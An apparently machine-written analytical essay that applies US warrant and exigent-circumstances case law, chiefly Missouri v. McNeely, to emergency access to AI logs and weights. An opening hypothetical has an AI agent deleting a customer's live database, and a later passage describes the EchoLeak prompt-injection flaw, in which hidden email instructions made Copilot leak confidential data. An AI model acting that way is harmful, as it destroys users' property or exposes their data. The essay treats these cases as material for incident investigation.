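# Does the risk of losing evidence justify emergency access to an AI system's logs and weights without prior approval?

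## Warrants, emergencies and the records an AI system leaves

When an AI system causes harm, investigators need its logs, the stored records of what it did, and sometimes its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, to find out why. Companies restrict access to both and delete many logs on a schedule. An investigator may therefore want to open the records without waiting for approval, arguing that they will soon be gone. American courts have spent decades considering an older version of that argument, in which police justify searching without a warrant by saying that evidence would otherwise be lost.

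Suppose a company lets an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own, using tools such as a browser or a command line) tidy up old files in a customer's cloud account. At nine in the evening, the agent deletes the customer's live order database. Staff switch the agent off within minutes, so it can do no further damage. But the developer's servers will erase part of the agent's logs at midnight, and the manager who must approve access to customer data is asleep with her phone off. The rules require prior authorisation, meaning an investigator must get somebody else's approval before looking. The engineer on call is technically able to open the logs without approval and has to decide whether to do so.

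### The warrant and the magistrate

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures by the government. It also sets the requirements for a warrant, a judge's written order permitting a search. Officers must show probable cause under oath and specify the place they will search and what they intend to seize.

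Search and seizure are separate acts. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court said that officials search when they infringe an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable, and seize property when they meaningfully interfere with someone's possession of it. Agents who hold back a sealed parcel have seized it, but they have not searched it until they look inside. The Court added that even when agents may lawfully seize a parcel to prevent the loss of suspected contraband, they need a warrant before they examine its contents. The distinction matters for computer records because anyone with access can copy them without reading them.

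Probable cause is a fairly modest standard. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court described it as a "fair probability" that evidence of a crime will be found in a particular place. Police had received an anonymous letter accusing a married couple of dealing drugs. Agents watched the husband fly to Florida and start driving north, much as the letter had predicted. The justices held that this was enough for a judge to issue a warrant, and they replaced an earlier two-part test for informants' tips with one that weighs all the facts together.

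Who applies the standard matters as much as how high it is. In *Johnson v. United States* (1948), a Seattle detective and four federal agents smelled burning opium outside a hotel room, knocked, went in, arrested the woman inside and found opium with smoking apparatus that was still warm. Justice Robert Jackson accepted that a magistrate might well have found probable cause in the smell alone. The U.S. Supreme Court still held the search unlawful because the officers, engaged in the "often competitive enterprise of ferreting out crime", had made a judgement that Jackson said belonged to "a neutral and detached magistrate". Their only reasons for not seeking a warrant were inconvenience and the short delay of preparing papers.

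Jackson also briefly considered the fumes, which he wrote would disperse in time. But nobody could have captured them for a courtroom, he reasoned, and the officers could describe the smell just as well after getting a warrant. Losing the fumes did not justify searching without a warrant, because a faster search would not have prevented the loss.

### When officers may skip the warrant

Officers may search without a warrant in exigent circumstances, which are emergencies that give them a pressing reason to act and no time to get a warrant. In *Lange v. California* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court listed the usual grounds: to help an injured person or prevent an imminent injury, to protect the officer, to stop a suspect from escaping, and to prevent the imminent destruction of evidence.

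The law gives police the most latitude to enter without a warrant when people are in danger. William Case, a Montana man, told his former girlfriend by phone that he was going to kill himself. She heard a pop and then nothing. Police looked through his windows, saw an empty holster and what they took for a suicide note, and went in about forty minutes after arriving. In *Case v. Montana* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that they needed an objectively reasonable basis for believing that someone inside faced serious danger, but not probable cause, which it regards as a standard specific to criminal investigation. But officers who enter this way may search no further than the emergency and their own safety require.

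An AI agent that is still running and deleting files would raise the same kind of concern. Someone who reads its live output to stop it can cite the danger as the reason, and doesn't need to argue that evidence might be lost. In the database case the agent is already off, so the risk of losing evidence is the only argument left for emergency access.

*Lange* concerned a police pursuit. Arthur Lange drove past a California highway patrol officer while playing loud music and honking his horn. When the officer switched on his overhead lights, Lange was about a hundred feet from home, and he continued into his garage. The officer followed him in without a warrant and noticed that he seemed drunk. The California Court of Appeal had ruled that chasing someone suspected of a misdemeanour, a lesser offence, always justifies following them into a home without a warrant. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion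 rejected that blanket rule. She wrote that many such chases involve an emergency, but whether a particular one does depends on its facts.

The lawyer the Court appointed to defend the California rule argued that these entries are reasonable whether or not any risk, such as the destruction of evidence, materialises in the particular case. Under a categorical rule, also called a "per se rule", the details of a case don't matter once it belongs to the right type. Under the alternative, called the totality of the circumstances, the officer has to justify the decision based on everything known at the time.

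The Court lists the destruction of evidence among the emergencies that can excuse police from getting a warrant. But the familiar examples involve a person who might destroy the evidence. In a 1976 case that Kagan discussed, police followed a drug suspect from her doorway into her house because they realistically expected her to get rid of the heroin if they waited. In the database case, a timer that somebody set months ago will delete the logs, without any action by a suspect. The nearest precedent is *Missouri v. McNeely* (2013), in which the Court refused to treat the natural loss of alcohol from a driver's blood as an emergency in every case.

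### What investigators learn from logs and weights

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses the definition of an AI incident from the OECD, an intergovernmental body: an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. Harm means injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a "hazard". The deleted database counts as harm to property. An incident need not involve a crime, which sets AI investigations apart from most of the cases in which judges worked out what probable cause means.

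Logs are the stored records of a system's inputs, outputs, reasoning traces, tool calls and accesses. Each kind bears on a different explanation of what went wrong. In the database case, an investigator would read the customer's prompt to see whether the request was ambiguous. The files and web pages the agent read might contain a planted instruction, an attack called prompt injection. Records from the scaffolding, the code that passes text between the model and its tools, could show that a warning from the database never reached the model. The reasoning trace, in which a model writes out its working before it acts, is the best place to look for a false assumption or an openly stated bad plan. Timestamps and session identifiers let the investigator put these records in order.

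EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, 365 Copilot, that researchers reported in 2025, shows how much investigators depend on such records. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot send confidential data to an attacker. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public advisories whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's own or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. The two faults probably need different repairs. To tell which occurred, an investigator would want the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning trace. Even the trace would not be conclusive, because a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its actions.

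The same logs hold customers' private messages and personal details, which is a major reason developers require approval before anyone opens them. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for a default period, extend it if an investigation needs more time, and include only redacted versions in incident reports.

Unlike logs, weights are a very long list of numbers that reveal almost nothing about the incident when read directly. To learn from them, an investigator has to run the model again on the same inputs and see whether it deletes the database again, or study which internal features are active when it does. A faithful re-run requires the same model version, software environment and settings, such as the random seed, along with the complete inputs. Those inputs come from the logs, so an investigator with only the weights could run the model but would not know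 what inputs it had received.

Copying the weights is also riskier than copying the logs. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so rushed access could expose the developer's most valuable asset. Ezell and colleagues think that a severe incident can justify access to the model's internals, but they suggest that investigators work on the developer's premises or through a purpose-built interface. A developer is also unlikely to delete the weights of a model it is still selling, so the concern about losing evidence applies mostly to logs.

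### Police, staff and invited outsiders

So far "investigator" has covered people whose legal positions have little in common: a police officer or regulator who wants a company's records, an engineer who wants to open her own employer's records, and an outside expert whom the company has invited to work out what happened.

The Fourth Amendment binds the officer and the regulator, so both must follow *McNeely*. Applying it to logs is complicated because the company holds them, while much of their content concerns its customers. Since the 1970s the Supreme Court has held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in what they voluntarily give a third party, though it has made an exception for long-term phone-location records. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (May 2026), a briefing for Congress, found no federal ruling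 on whether users keep such an expectation in their chatbot histories. Investigators already appear to be seeking warrants for some of this material under a statute on stored communications.

The engineer's position is quite different under the U.S. Supreme Court's 1921 decision in *Burdeau v. McDowell*. A firm had dismissed a manager, J. C. McDowell, for alleged fraud and sent a company officer and detectives to his Pittsburgh office. While the detectives controlled the rooms, somebody blew open two safes and forced open his desk, and the firm shipped his private papers to New York. It later gave one of his letters to the Justice Department. The justices assumed that McDowell could seek redress from whoever had taken his property. But no federal official had taken part in the seizure or known of it until months later, so the Court found no Fourth Amendment violation. Justice Louis Brandeis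 dissented because he thought officials should not keep papers they knew to be stolen, though he conceded that the Constitution might not require their return.

The facts of *Jacobsen* are closer to what ordinarily happens at a technology company. Federal Express employees, following a written company policy on insurance claims, opened a parcel torn by a forklift and found bags of white powder. This was not a search under the Fourth Amendment, however intrusive it was. The federal agents they called in could look again at what the employees had already seen, but a significantly wider search would need its own justification. The Court contrasted an earlier case in which private employees had opened a misdirected carton of films without watching them, and the FBI violated the amendment by projecting the films without a warrant. By that reasoning, police who receive a log that staff have already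 read are in a stronger position than police who receive one unopened, at least if customers have any protected privacy in it.

Even so, the engineer may be breaking company rules, a customer contract or a privacy statute. *"Volunteer" Searches (2023)*, an article in the University of Pittsburgh Law Review, calls the requirement of government involvement "ironclad constitutional law" but notes that a person whose privacy another citizen invades may still have a claim in tort, the law of civil wrongs.

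An outside expert hired by the developer is normally also a private party, unless the government directs the work. According to *Admissibility of Evidence Located in Searches by Private Persons*, a search stops being private once police explicitly ask someone to carry it out, and searches required by regulation, such as airport checks of carry-on bags, are not private either. The mere presence of police at a lawful private search does not make it a government search. So a consultant who opens an agent's logs because the FBI asked her to is conducting a government search. Some invited outsiders are themselves government bodies. The UK and US AI safety institutes, for example, tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release, but they did so in collaboration with the company, and consent ordinarily removes the need for a warrant.

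Gray (2024), in *Is Google a State Agent*, disputes where courts draw this line. He argues that many powerful technology companies are already state agents under established doctrine, because they routinely share the results of their surveillance with a government that has come to expect them. If judges agreed, an engineer's look at the logs might count as a government search. That seems implausible when no official has asked her to look and she only wants to know why a database disappeared. It would be more plausible if a US law required developers to inspect their logs after every incident and report what they found.

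For the engineer and the privately hired expert, *McNeely* can only be an analogy, and no court or author seems to have applied it to AI incident response. The situations are similar in that someone wants access, someone else is supposed to approve it, and the evidence may be lost before that person decides. But the engineer's employer has no Fourth Amendment right against its own staff. Its approval rules protect customers' privacy, trade secrets and the security of the weights, so *McNeely*'s conclusion applies only if its reasoning also holds for those interests.

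The categorical claim to test is that a risk of losing evidence always justifies opening an AI system's logs or weights without prior authorisation. One convincing counterexample would defeat it. The weaker claim, that such a risk is sometimes enough, is much easier to defend because it needs only one convincing example. The engineer with three hours left might have a good case, depending on whether a second manager could approve access, whether anyone could pause the deletion, and how much of the same information survives elsewhere. Under the categorical rule, she would not have to check any of this, because the scheduled deletion alone would justify access.

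## What the Supreme Court decided in Missouri v. McNeely

In *McNeely*, Missouri asked the Supreme Court for a categorical rule that police don't need a warrant for a blood test when they have probable cause to suspect drunk driving. The state argued that because a driver's body steadily eliminates alcohol, no other reason was needed to skip the warrant. Its lawyers relied on a 1966 decision that Tyler McNeely's lawyers read quite differently.

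### Schmerber and its "special facts"

In November 1964, a man named Schmerber crashed his car into a tree and went to hospital with injuries. A police officer who had smelled liquor on his breath at the scene arrested him at the hospital within two hours of the accident. Schmerber refused a blood test on his lawyer's advice, but the officer had a physician take a sample anyway. A Los Angeles court convicted him, partly on the basis of the result.

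In *Schmerber v. California* (1966), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the blood test by five votes to four. Justice William Brennan reasoned that police ordinarily need a warrant to search a home, and should need one at least as much to search inside a body. He wrote that if they have no clear indication that they will find evidence there, they must "suffer the risk" of losing it. The officer in this case had a clear indication, and he might reasonably have believed he faced an emergency. Schmerber's alcohol level was falling, and police had already spent time taking him to hospital and investigating the crash, so there was no time to find a magistrate. Brennan concluded that, "given these special facts", the officer could act without a warrant. He added that the judgment covered only the facts in the record.

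Brennan had not made clear how much depended on the special facts. If falling blood alcohol was enough on its own to create an emergency, police could skip the warrant in every drunk-driving case. If it wasn't, an ordinary roadside stop might not count as an emergency at all. State supreme courts disagreed: according to a footnote in *McNeely* on FindLaw, those of Minnesota, Wisconsin and Idaho treated the decline as an emergency in itself, while those of Iowa and Utah did not. The federal government took Missouri's side. Verrilli, Breuer and colleagues argued in *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner* that Brennan had not based his decision on how long a warrant would take. According to the official transcript of the argument in *Missouri v. McNeely* (2013), Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg asked why, if that was so, the earlier Court had discussed the hospital trip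 and the crash when it could have written a much shorter opinion.

### The stop and the officer's testimony

Justice Sonia Sotomayor's opinion in *Missouri v. McNeely* (2013) describes an ordinary drunk-driving stop. At about 2:08 a.m., a highway patrol officer stopped McNeely's truck for speeding and repeatedly crossing the centre line. McNeely had bloodshot eyes and slurred speech, and he admitted to "a couple of beers". He did badly on roadside sobriety tests and refused to blow into a portable breath tester, so the officer arrested him. On the way to the station, McNeely indicated that he would refuse a breath test there too, so the officer drove him to a hospital instead. There the officer read him a form warning that if he refused a blood test, he would lose his licence for a year and prosecutors could use the refusal against him. McNeely still refused, and at about 2:35 a.m. a laboratory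 technician took his blood on the officer's orders. His blood alcohol level was 0.154 percent, nearly twice the legal limit of 0.08.

McNeely's lawyers asked the trial judge to suppress the blood test result, which means keeping it out of evidence because police had obtained it unlawfully. The testimony of the officer, Corporal Mark Winder, supported their argument. *Brief for Respondent*, by Shapiro, Edwards and colleagues, reproduces his answers. He said that no emergency had required him to get the blood immediately, and that he had not tried to contact a prosecutor, though he was sure one was on call. In more than seventeen years he had sought fewer than ten warrants for blood, and he had never failed to get one because a prosecutor or judge was unavailable. The county had a standard form, but he didn't use it because he had read an opinion piece by a state prosecutor suggesting that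 a change in Missouri law had made warrants unnecessary.

The judge excluded the blood test, and the Missouri Supreme Court agreed. When the state appealed again, it argued only that falling blood alcohol is always an emergency, not that Winder had faced one that night. The justices therefore had to rule on the categorical claim without any special facts to support it.

### Gradual loss and unavoidable delay

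Only parts of Sotomayor's opinion are binding. Five justices joined Parts I, II-A, II-B and IV, which are the opinion of the Court. Four joined Parts II-C and III, which state the views of a plurality and do not bind other courts.

In Part II-A, Sotomayor first explained that pushing a needle into someone's vein to collect criminal evidence invades one of the deepest expectations of privacy a person has, so police need either a warrant or a recognised exception. An AI agent's logs can be opened without piercing anyone's body, so anyone who borrows the Court's reasoning has to ask separately how serious an intrusion it is to open them. Whether the emergency exception applies depends on the totality of the circumstances. Sotomayor acknowledged in a footnote that a few other exceptions are categorical, including those for searching cars and people under arrest. Under these, an officer need not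 show that the danger behind the rule was present. But an officer who claims an emergency is claiming that there was no time to get a warrant, and whether there was time varies from case to case.

In Part II-B, which contains the main argument, Sotomayor accepted that blood alcohol declines in every drunk driver and that a long delay makes a test less useful, but she denied that a categorical rule follows. Blood alcohol falls gradually and fairly predictably, whereas a suspect can get rid of drugs or other evidence in a moment, which leaves police in what an earlier case called a "now or never" situation. If police can reasonably get a warrant without "significantly undermining the efficacy of the search", they must do so, even if some evidence is lost in the meantime.

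Police also lose time driving the suspect to a medical facility and finding somebody trained to draw blood, whether or not they apply for a warrant. A second officer can seek the warrant during the drive, and if that adds no significant delay, Sotomayor saw "no plausible justification" for skipping it. At the argument, Saharsky, the government's lawyer, had objected that there is typically only one officer at the scene, who has to drive, deal with the suspect and also swear to the facts. That is a good reason to excuse a lone officer in a particular case, but it hardly justifies excusing two officers who could have shared the work.

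### How fast the evidence fades

Testimony in the trial court put the usual decline in blood alcohol at 0.015 to 0.02 percentage points an hour, once the body has absorbed all the alcohol. McNeely's level was 0.154 percent when the technician took his blood, 0.074 points over the limit of 0.08. At those rates he would have stayed above the limit for another 3.7 to 4.9 hours, until between about 6:15 and 7:30 in the morning. Chief Justice John Roberts cited a wider range of 0.01 to 0.025 points an hour, which gives about 3 to 7.4 hours.

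A patrol sergeant testified that a warrant usually took an hour and a half to two hours. After two more hours, McNeely's level would have been between 0.114 and 0.124, still well above the limit. The sergeant's estimate may also have been too high. McNeely's lawyers produced records of six recent warrants for blood in the same county, and five were approved within 30 minutes of the application. The trial judge made no finding about how long a warrant would have taken that night.

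This arithmetic makes delay look safer than it is, because prosecutors need to know the driver's alcohol level while he was driving. If police test him later, an expert has to estimate that earlier level by retrograde extrapolation. In its simplest form, the expert multiplies the hours since driving by an assumed rate of decline and adds the result to the test reading. Suppose a test two hours after a stop shows 0.05. At 0.015 to 0.02 points an hour, the driver's earlier level was between 0.08 and 0.09, at or over the limit. With Roberts's wider range, it was between 0.07 and 0.10, so he may have been under the limit. The estimate depends more on the expert's choice of rate as the wait gets longer.

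A suspect's alcohol level might also have been rising when police stopped him, because someone who finished a drink just before driving may still have been absorbing alcohol. Verrilli and colleagues listed other things an expert may need and police may not know, including when and how much the suspect drank, whether he ate, and his weight and drinking history. Defence lawyers routinely attack these estimates, and some courts have rejected them. In some states, a test can establish the offence directly only if it is taken within two or three hours of driving, so police who relied on the full four-hour window could miss the deadline.

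Delay most helps drivers close to the limit, who may escape conviction altogether. Someone at 0.09 drops to 0.08 in 30 to 40 minutes. After an hour and a half, a test would show less than 0.07, and the prosecution would depend on extrapolating back to the earlier level and on what the officer had seen. Sotomayor conceded much of this in Part II-B, writing that longer intervals may raise doubts about the extrapolation, and that delays in getting warrants may therefore create emergencies in the regular course of police work.

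### Faster warrants and the reason to build them

When Brennan wrote *Schmerber*, officers had to take a warrant application to a magistrate in person. Since 1977, federal magistrates have been able to issue warrants based on sworn testimony given by telephone, and by 2013 most states allowed some form of remote application. Roberts, who disagreed with Sotomayor about the rule, noted that judges in Utah had issued warrants in as little as five minutes. Shapiro and colleagues described a Kansas county where getting a warrant and a blood sample had once taken two officers and up to two hours. After the county bought its judges iPads, one officer could do both in about 45 minutes, including about 15 for the warrant. Missouri still required written applications but let police send them electronically.

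At oral argument, the justices disagreed about what a quick call to a judge would achieve. Justice Stephen Breyer thought an officer would be a little more careful if he had to explain himself to somebody trained to question police, and that this would protect drivers who hadn't been wobbling. Justice Antonin Scalia doubted it, because every application would describe the same smell of alcohol and the same failed tests, and the magistrate would have to approve it. He asked whether judges ever turned these warrants down and bet that they didn't. McNeely's lawyer did not know, but replied that judges rarely refuse warrants of any kind. Scalia nevertheless voted for McNeely. A low refusal rate is weak evidence that review is pointless, since officers who expect questions may not bring their worst applications to a judge.

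Sotomayor then argued that Missouri's rule would ignore future improvements in warrant procedures. In Part II-B, quoting the Utah Supreme Court, she added that the rule "might well diminish the incentive" to find faster ways of getting warrants. If police may always take blood without a warrant, a faster procedure gets them no better evidence in these cases, so there is one less reason to pay for it. If the slow procedure then stays in place, its delays make waiting for approval seem impractical.

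Missouri's lawyer had already conceded, when Justice Elena Kagan asked about a world in which police everywhere could get warrants in 15 or 20 minutes, that routine 15-minute warrants would probably change the outcome. Scalia suggested to Saharsky that once the Court had excused police from getting warrants, "the game's up", however much procedures improved. She replied that the Court would take it into account if every officer had an iPad and judges were always on duty. Scalia asked why that judgement shouldn't be made case by case now.

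Roberts called the incentive argument "not plausible". He pointed out that police need warrants quickly in many kinds of investigations and would be unlikely to keep a slow system just to avoid applying for them in occasional drunk-driving cases. Justice Samuel Alito had similarly said at oral argument that police have a good reason to get a warrant even when the law doesn't require one, because it protects the search from later challenge.

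Neither side offered direct evidence about how a categorical rule would change the speed of warrants. Roberts is probably right about large police forces, but his reply would be weaker for an organisation that seldom needs urgent approval for anything else. If a software company's engineers could open logs without approval whenever the logs were about to be deleted, the company would have little reason to pay a second manager to be on call at night.

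The Court's approach has a milder version of the same defect. If the time needed to get a warrant helps determine whether there was an emergency, counties with slow processes will have more emergencies than counties with fast ones. Sotomayor seemed to see this danger at oral argument, when she asked whether the Court should judge reasonableness by the least efficient jurisdictions or by reasonably efficient ones, but her opinion leaves the question largely unanswered. Under the Court's case-by-case test, the state at least has to defend its delay in court, which Missouri's rule would not have required.

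### Roberts's alternative

Roberts, joined by Breyer and Alito, agreed that Missouri's rule was too broad. But he complained that a police officer reading the Court's opinion would have "no idea" what the Constitution required. Drunk-driving stops are usually similar, so he thought the Court could offer a workable rule for them. Under his rule, an officer must seek a warrant if there is time to get one before medical staff can draw the blood. The staff may draw it without a warrant if the officer could reasonably conclude that there isn't enough time, or has applied for a warrant and has no answer when the staff are ready.

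Roberts did not think the gradual decline in blood alcohol made a test less urgent. A fire may spread gradually, he wrote, and firefighters still have every right to respond at once. He also did not accept that estimating the earlier level from a late test was good enough. When a suspect is about to flush drugs down a toilet, the Court does not make police wait outside just because they may find drug equipment elsewhere in the house or get an accomplice to testify. Roberts likewise saw no reason to make police settle for second-best evidence of drunkenness.

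Suppose a nurse at the hospital is ready to draw blood at 2:35 and a judge will rule on the warrant request at 2:50. During those 15 minutes, the driver's blood alcohol would fall by at most 0.005 percentage points. Roberts would let the nurse draw the blood at 2:35. The Court's test would probably require the officer to wait, because a loss that small would rarely undermine the search. McNeely might well have lost under Roberts's rule, since only about 25 minutes passed between the stop and the blood draw. Roberts would have sent the case back for the Missouri courts to decide.

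Sotomayor, writing for four justices in Part II-C, answered that his rule would let an officer who happened to stop a driver near an emergency room have blood taken immediately, even if everyone agreed that a warrant would involve very little delay. She also thought the rule would give police a reason to shorten the time before the blood draw, perhaps by doing it at the roadside. The emergency-room case must be rare, but the second worry had some basis in practice. McNeely's lawyers cited an Arizona deputy who tried to take blood from a man leaning over the trunk of a patrol car. The man flinched, and after two attempts the deputy had one partly filled vial instead of the standard two full ones.

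### Thomas's case for the general rule

Justice Clarence Thomas accepted Missouri's argument in full. In his dissent, available on FindLaw, he wrote that the continuous destruction of alcohol in the blood is itself an emergency, regardless of how long it takes or how much evidence will survive.

Thomas illustrated this with a hypothetical bonfire. Officers watch a worker carry bundles of what they have good reason to think is marijuana out of a warehouse and throw them into the flames. Working alone, he will need hours to burn everything, and the officers could probably get a warrant in that time. Thomas argued that they need not stand and watch, because even if some of the drugs survive, the sentence may depend on the quantity.

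The amount of alcohol matters in drunk driving cases too. In 2005, 32 states and the District of Columbia imposed extra penalties at a level of 0.15 or higher. In Missouri, a first offender above that level could get a suspended sentence only by completing drug treatment. McNeely tested at 0.154, and at the usual rates his blood alcohol would have fallen to 0.15 in only 12 to 16 minutes. The window of nearly four hours that his lawyers emphasised applies only to the lower threshold.

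The bonfire comparison is imperfect because the officers have other ways to save the drugs. They could stop the worker and guard the warehouse until a judge replied, much as police in *Illinois v. McArthur* (2001) kept a man out of his trailer so that he couldn't destroy evidence. Police can't stop a suspect's body from breaking down alcohol, so the need for speed is greater in the blood case. But the only way to preserve that evidence is to draw the suspect's blood, which normally requires a warrant.

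Thomas's practical objection is stronger. An officer cannot know how drunk a suspect is before the test, and may not know how long it will take to wake a magistrate, reach the hospital or find somebody to draw blood. Thomas wrote that the Court's approach makes the officer guess whether a warrant will arrive before too much evidence is lost. Verrilli and colleagues had made the same point and added that police lack both the time and the training to estimate how quickly alcohol will leave a particular person's body.

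In a footnote to Part III, which only four justices joined, Sotomayor replied that officers usually know how warrants work in their own area and can make a reasonable estimate of the delay. Judges should assess that estimate from the officer's position at the time, which allows for honest mistakes about timing. This standard doesn't specify how much loss of evidence is too much, and Thomas and Roberts both had reason to complain about that.

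### What the plurality added

In Part III, Sotomayor and three colleagues took up the remaining arguments for a general rule. They noted that courts already apply fact-heavy tests to harder decisions, including an officer's split-second choice to use deadly force. The plurality accepted that drunk driving is a terrible problem, with 9,878 people killed in alcohol-related crashes in 2011. But it reasoned that the seriousness of a crime does not by itself show that police had no time to get a warrant in a given case.

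The plurality also thought states could enforce drunk-driving laws without the rule. Every state treats driving as consent to alcohol testing after an arrest, and typically suspends or revokes the licence of anyone who withdraws that consent. Most states already restricted or banned blood tests on drivers who refused, and the plurality knew of no evidence that these limits had weakened enforcement.

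McNeely's lawyers also questioned how much prosecutors need the blood result. In an ordinary drunk-driving case, prosecutors can rely on what the officer saw, the roadside tests and the driver's refusal to be tested. A federal traffic-safety study of five counties found no clear relationship between refusing an alcohol test and the likelihood of conviction. The finding isn't conclusive, because prosecutors may work harder on cases that lack a test, and a charge based on a specific alcohol level still requires proof of that level. But it suggests that prosecutors can often win a case after losing the best single piece of evidence.

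### Kennedy's vote and what the Court left open

Justice Anthony Kennedy supplied the fifth vote but did not join Parts II-C and III. He agreed that each case depends on its circumstances, but he did not want anyone to conclude that rules were impossible. He thought states could adopt guidelines and procedures that would allow blood tests without a warrant "in any number of instances". He considered the case suitable for deciding only that police have no blanket exemption from the warrant requirement. His view on the value of clear instructions was closer to Roberts's than the votes suggest.

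Eight of the nine justices rejected Missouri's rule that falling blood alcohol always excuses a warrant. SCOTUSblog's *Missouri v. McNeely* gives the vote as 5–4, but Roberts, Breyer and Alito, who were not among the five, also rejected the rule. The result was foreseeable from the oral argument. The New York Times' *Justices Look at Legality of Drunken-Driving Test* (2013) described justices who had little enthusiasm for a categorical rule and were looking for a middle ground.

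In Part IV, which a majority joined, Sotomayor wrote that the loss of evidence is among the factors judges must consider. With so many arrests across the country, she wrote, the expected delay in getting a warrant will sometimes justify a blood test without one. She added that *Schmerber* should not be read to require a crash or an injury. Even in a routine stop, slow local procedures or an unavailable magistrate may create an emergency.

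Justice Sotomayor gave no full list of factors, because Missouri had argued only for the general rule and the record contained little that would help her write one. McNeely's lawyers had proposed a list, which is a fair guide to what a judge would consider in such a case. It covers whether anything delayed the officers at the scene, how many officers were there, how far they had to drive, how long warrants usually take locally, whether the state's courts accept blood-alcohol calculations based on a late test, and whether the officer tried to apply for a warrant. The Court took up drunk-driving cases again in *Birchfield v. North Dakota* (2016) and *Mitchell v. Wisconsin* (2019).

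## Later rulings on emergencies and lost evidence

Three years after *McNeely*, the Supreme Court allowed police to give a breath test without a warrant to anyone they arrest for drunk driving. The justices relied on the categorical exception for searching people under arrest and did not widen the emergency exception.

### Breath tests and blood tests

*Birchfield v. North Dakota* (2016, FindLaw) concerned three drivers. Danny Birchfield refused a blood test after driving into a ditch in North Dakota, and William Bernard refused a breath test in Minnesota. Both states treated refusal as a crime. Steve Beylund agreed to a blood test after a North Dakota officer told him that refusing was criminal. Justice Alito, writing for the majority, weighed how far each test intrudes on privacy against how much the state needs the result.

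A breath test requires the driver to blow into a tube for 4 to 15 seconds, which Alito compared to blowing up a party balloon. The machine reports one number, and police keep no sample. A blood test requires piercing the driver's skin and gives police a sample they could store and test for other things. Alito concluded that officers may demand a breath test without a warrant, but not a blood test, because the breath test is good enough in most cases. The Court reversed Birchfield's conviction, let the case against Bernard stand, and told the North Dakota courts to reconsider whether Beylund had really consented.

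This comparison applies to an AI agent's logs more easily than *McNeely*'s concern about needles does. A query that returns only the times and targets of the agent's delete commands would resemble a breath test. Copying the full transcripts would be closer to taking a blood sample, because an engineer could then search the customer's private messages for anything. By Alito's reasoning, she has a weaker case for opening the transcripts without approval if the narrow query would answer her question.

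Bernard argued that alcohol breaking down naturally is different from a suspect destroying evidence. Alito replied that the distinction "makes little sense", since the state loses the evidence either way. That suggests a deletion timer can threaten evidence as much as an employee who deletes it to hide guilt. But Alito was discussing searches after an arrest, and he left in place *McNeely*'s rule that judges must assess each emergency on its facts.

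Alito also doubted that warrants would protect drivers much. Like Scalia at the *McNeely* argument, he thought the applications would all look alike, and he added that every warrant would authorise the same test. Prior approval could give an AI system's customers more protection, because the approver can decide which customers' logs, which hours and which parts of a conversation the investigator may read.

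Alito also worried about the workload for judges and magistrates. North Dakota had 51 district judges and 31 magistrates for nearly 7,000 drunk-driving arrests a year, and 20 of its 53 counties had no magistrate. That averages fewer than two warrant applications a week for each official, although arrests cluster at night and some judges cover large rural areas. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ginsburg, dissented on breath tests, seeing no reason to think that getting a warrant first was always impractical.

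### An hour on the telephone

After *Birchfield*, police still needed a warrant or an emergency to take a driver's blood without his consent. In *North Dakota v. Sauter* (2018), the North Dakota Supreme Court considered a case in which an officer had tried and failed to get a warrant. Steven Sauter was badly hurt in a crash that killed another driver at about 10:55 p.m. on 31 August 2016. A first responder told the highway patrol officer at the scene that Sauter smelled of alcohol, but the officer couldn't get near him because medics were treating him. At midnight the officer phoned his supervisor, Sergeant Matthew Denault, who went to meet Sauter at a hospital in Fargo. Denault found him unconscious with a breathing tube, smelled alcohol and decided to apply for a warrant.

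Denault called the on-call prosecutor at 1:39 a.m. She told him to ask the jail which judge was on duty, and the jail told him to call the prosecutor. The dispatcher had no phone numbers for judges and transferred him to the Fargo police, who said an investigator could help. Denault was waiting for the investigator to call back when he learned that staff were preparing Sauter for surgery. He arrested Sauter at 2:51, and a nurse drew the blood at 2:59.

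The court upheld the test. The officers had a death to investigate and a suspect they couldn't reach. Denault had also spent over an hour seeking a warrant, whereas the officer in *McNeely* had not tried to get one. The surgery also made the loss of evidence more sudden. Sauter's blood alcohol had been falling gradually, but once he was in the operating room, police might have been unable to test it for hours. Sauter argued that police could have applied for a warrant earlier, but the court said it should judge them by the circumstances at the time, not with hindsight.

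Justice Daniel Crothers, joined by one colleague, agreed but thought the search was close to unconstitutional. Neither officer had been taught to get a warrant by phone or fax, even though a state rule had allowed electronic applications since March 2013. Crothers wrote that in future, failing to use the faster procedures would probably "reduce the weight of any claimed exigency".

Slow approval procedures make it easier to claim an emergency, a problem that *McNeely* left open and Crothers's warning partly answers. Under his approach, a company whose only approver switches her phone off at night might have an excuse the first time an engineer can't reach her. The excuse would be much weaker if the company still had no backup approver at the next incident. Crothers spoke for only two of the five justices, though, and the majority didn't adopt his warning as a rule.

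### The unconscious driver

The Supreme Court came closest to a general rule in *Mitchell v. Wisconsin* (2019). Police had arrested Gerald Mitchell in 2013 after a preliminary breath test showed an alcohol level of 0.24 percent. He passed out before they could give him a formal breath test, so they took him to a hospital. Staff there drew a blood sample that showed 0.222 percent, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2019).

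In *Birchfield*, Alito had written that there was no reason to think unconscious drivers were common in these arrests, and that police could apply for a warrant if they met one. In *Mitchell*, he wrote for a four-justice plurality that thought police could generally do without the warrant. According to the plurality opinion, quoted by the legal news site Constitutional Law Reporter, an emergency exists when alcohol evidence is disappearing and some other factor creates "pressing health, safety, or law enforcement needs" that take priority over a warrant application. The plurality held that both conditions are met when a driver is unconscious.

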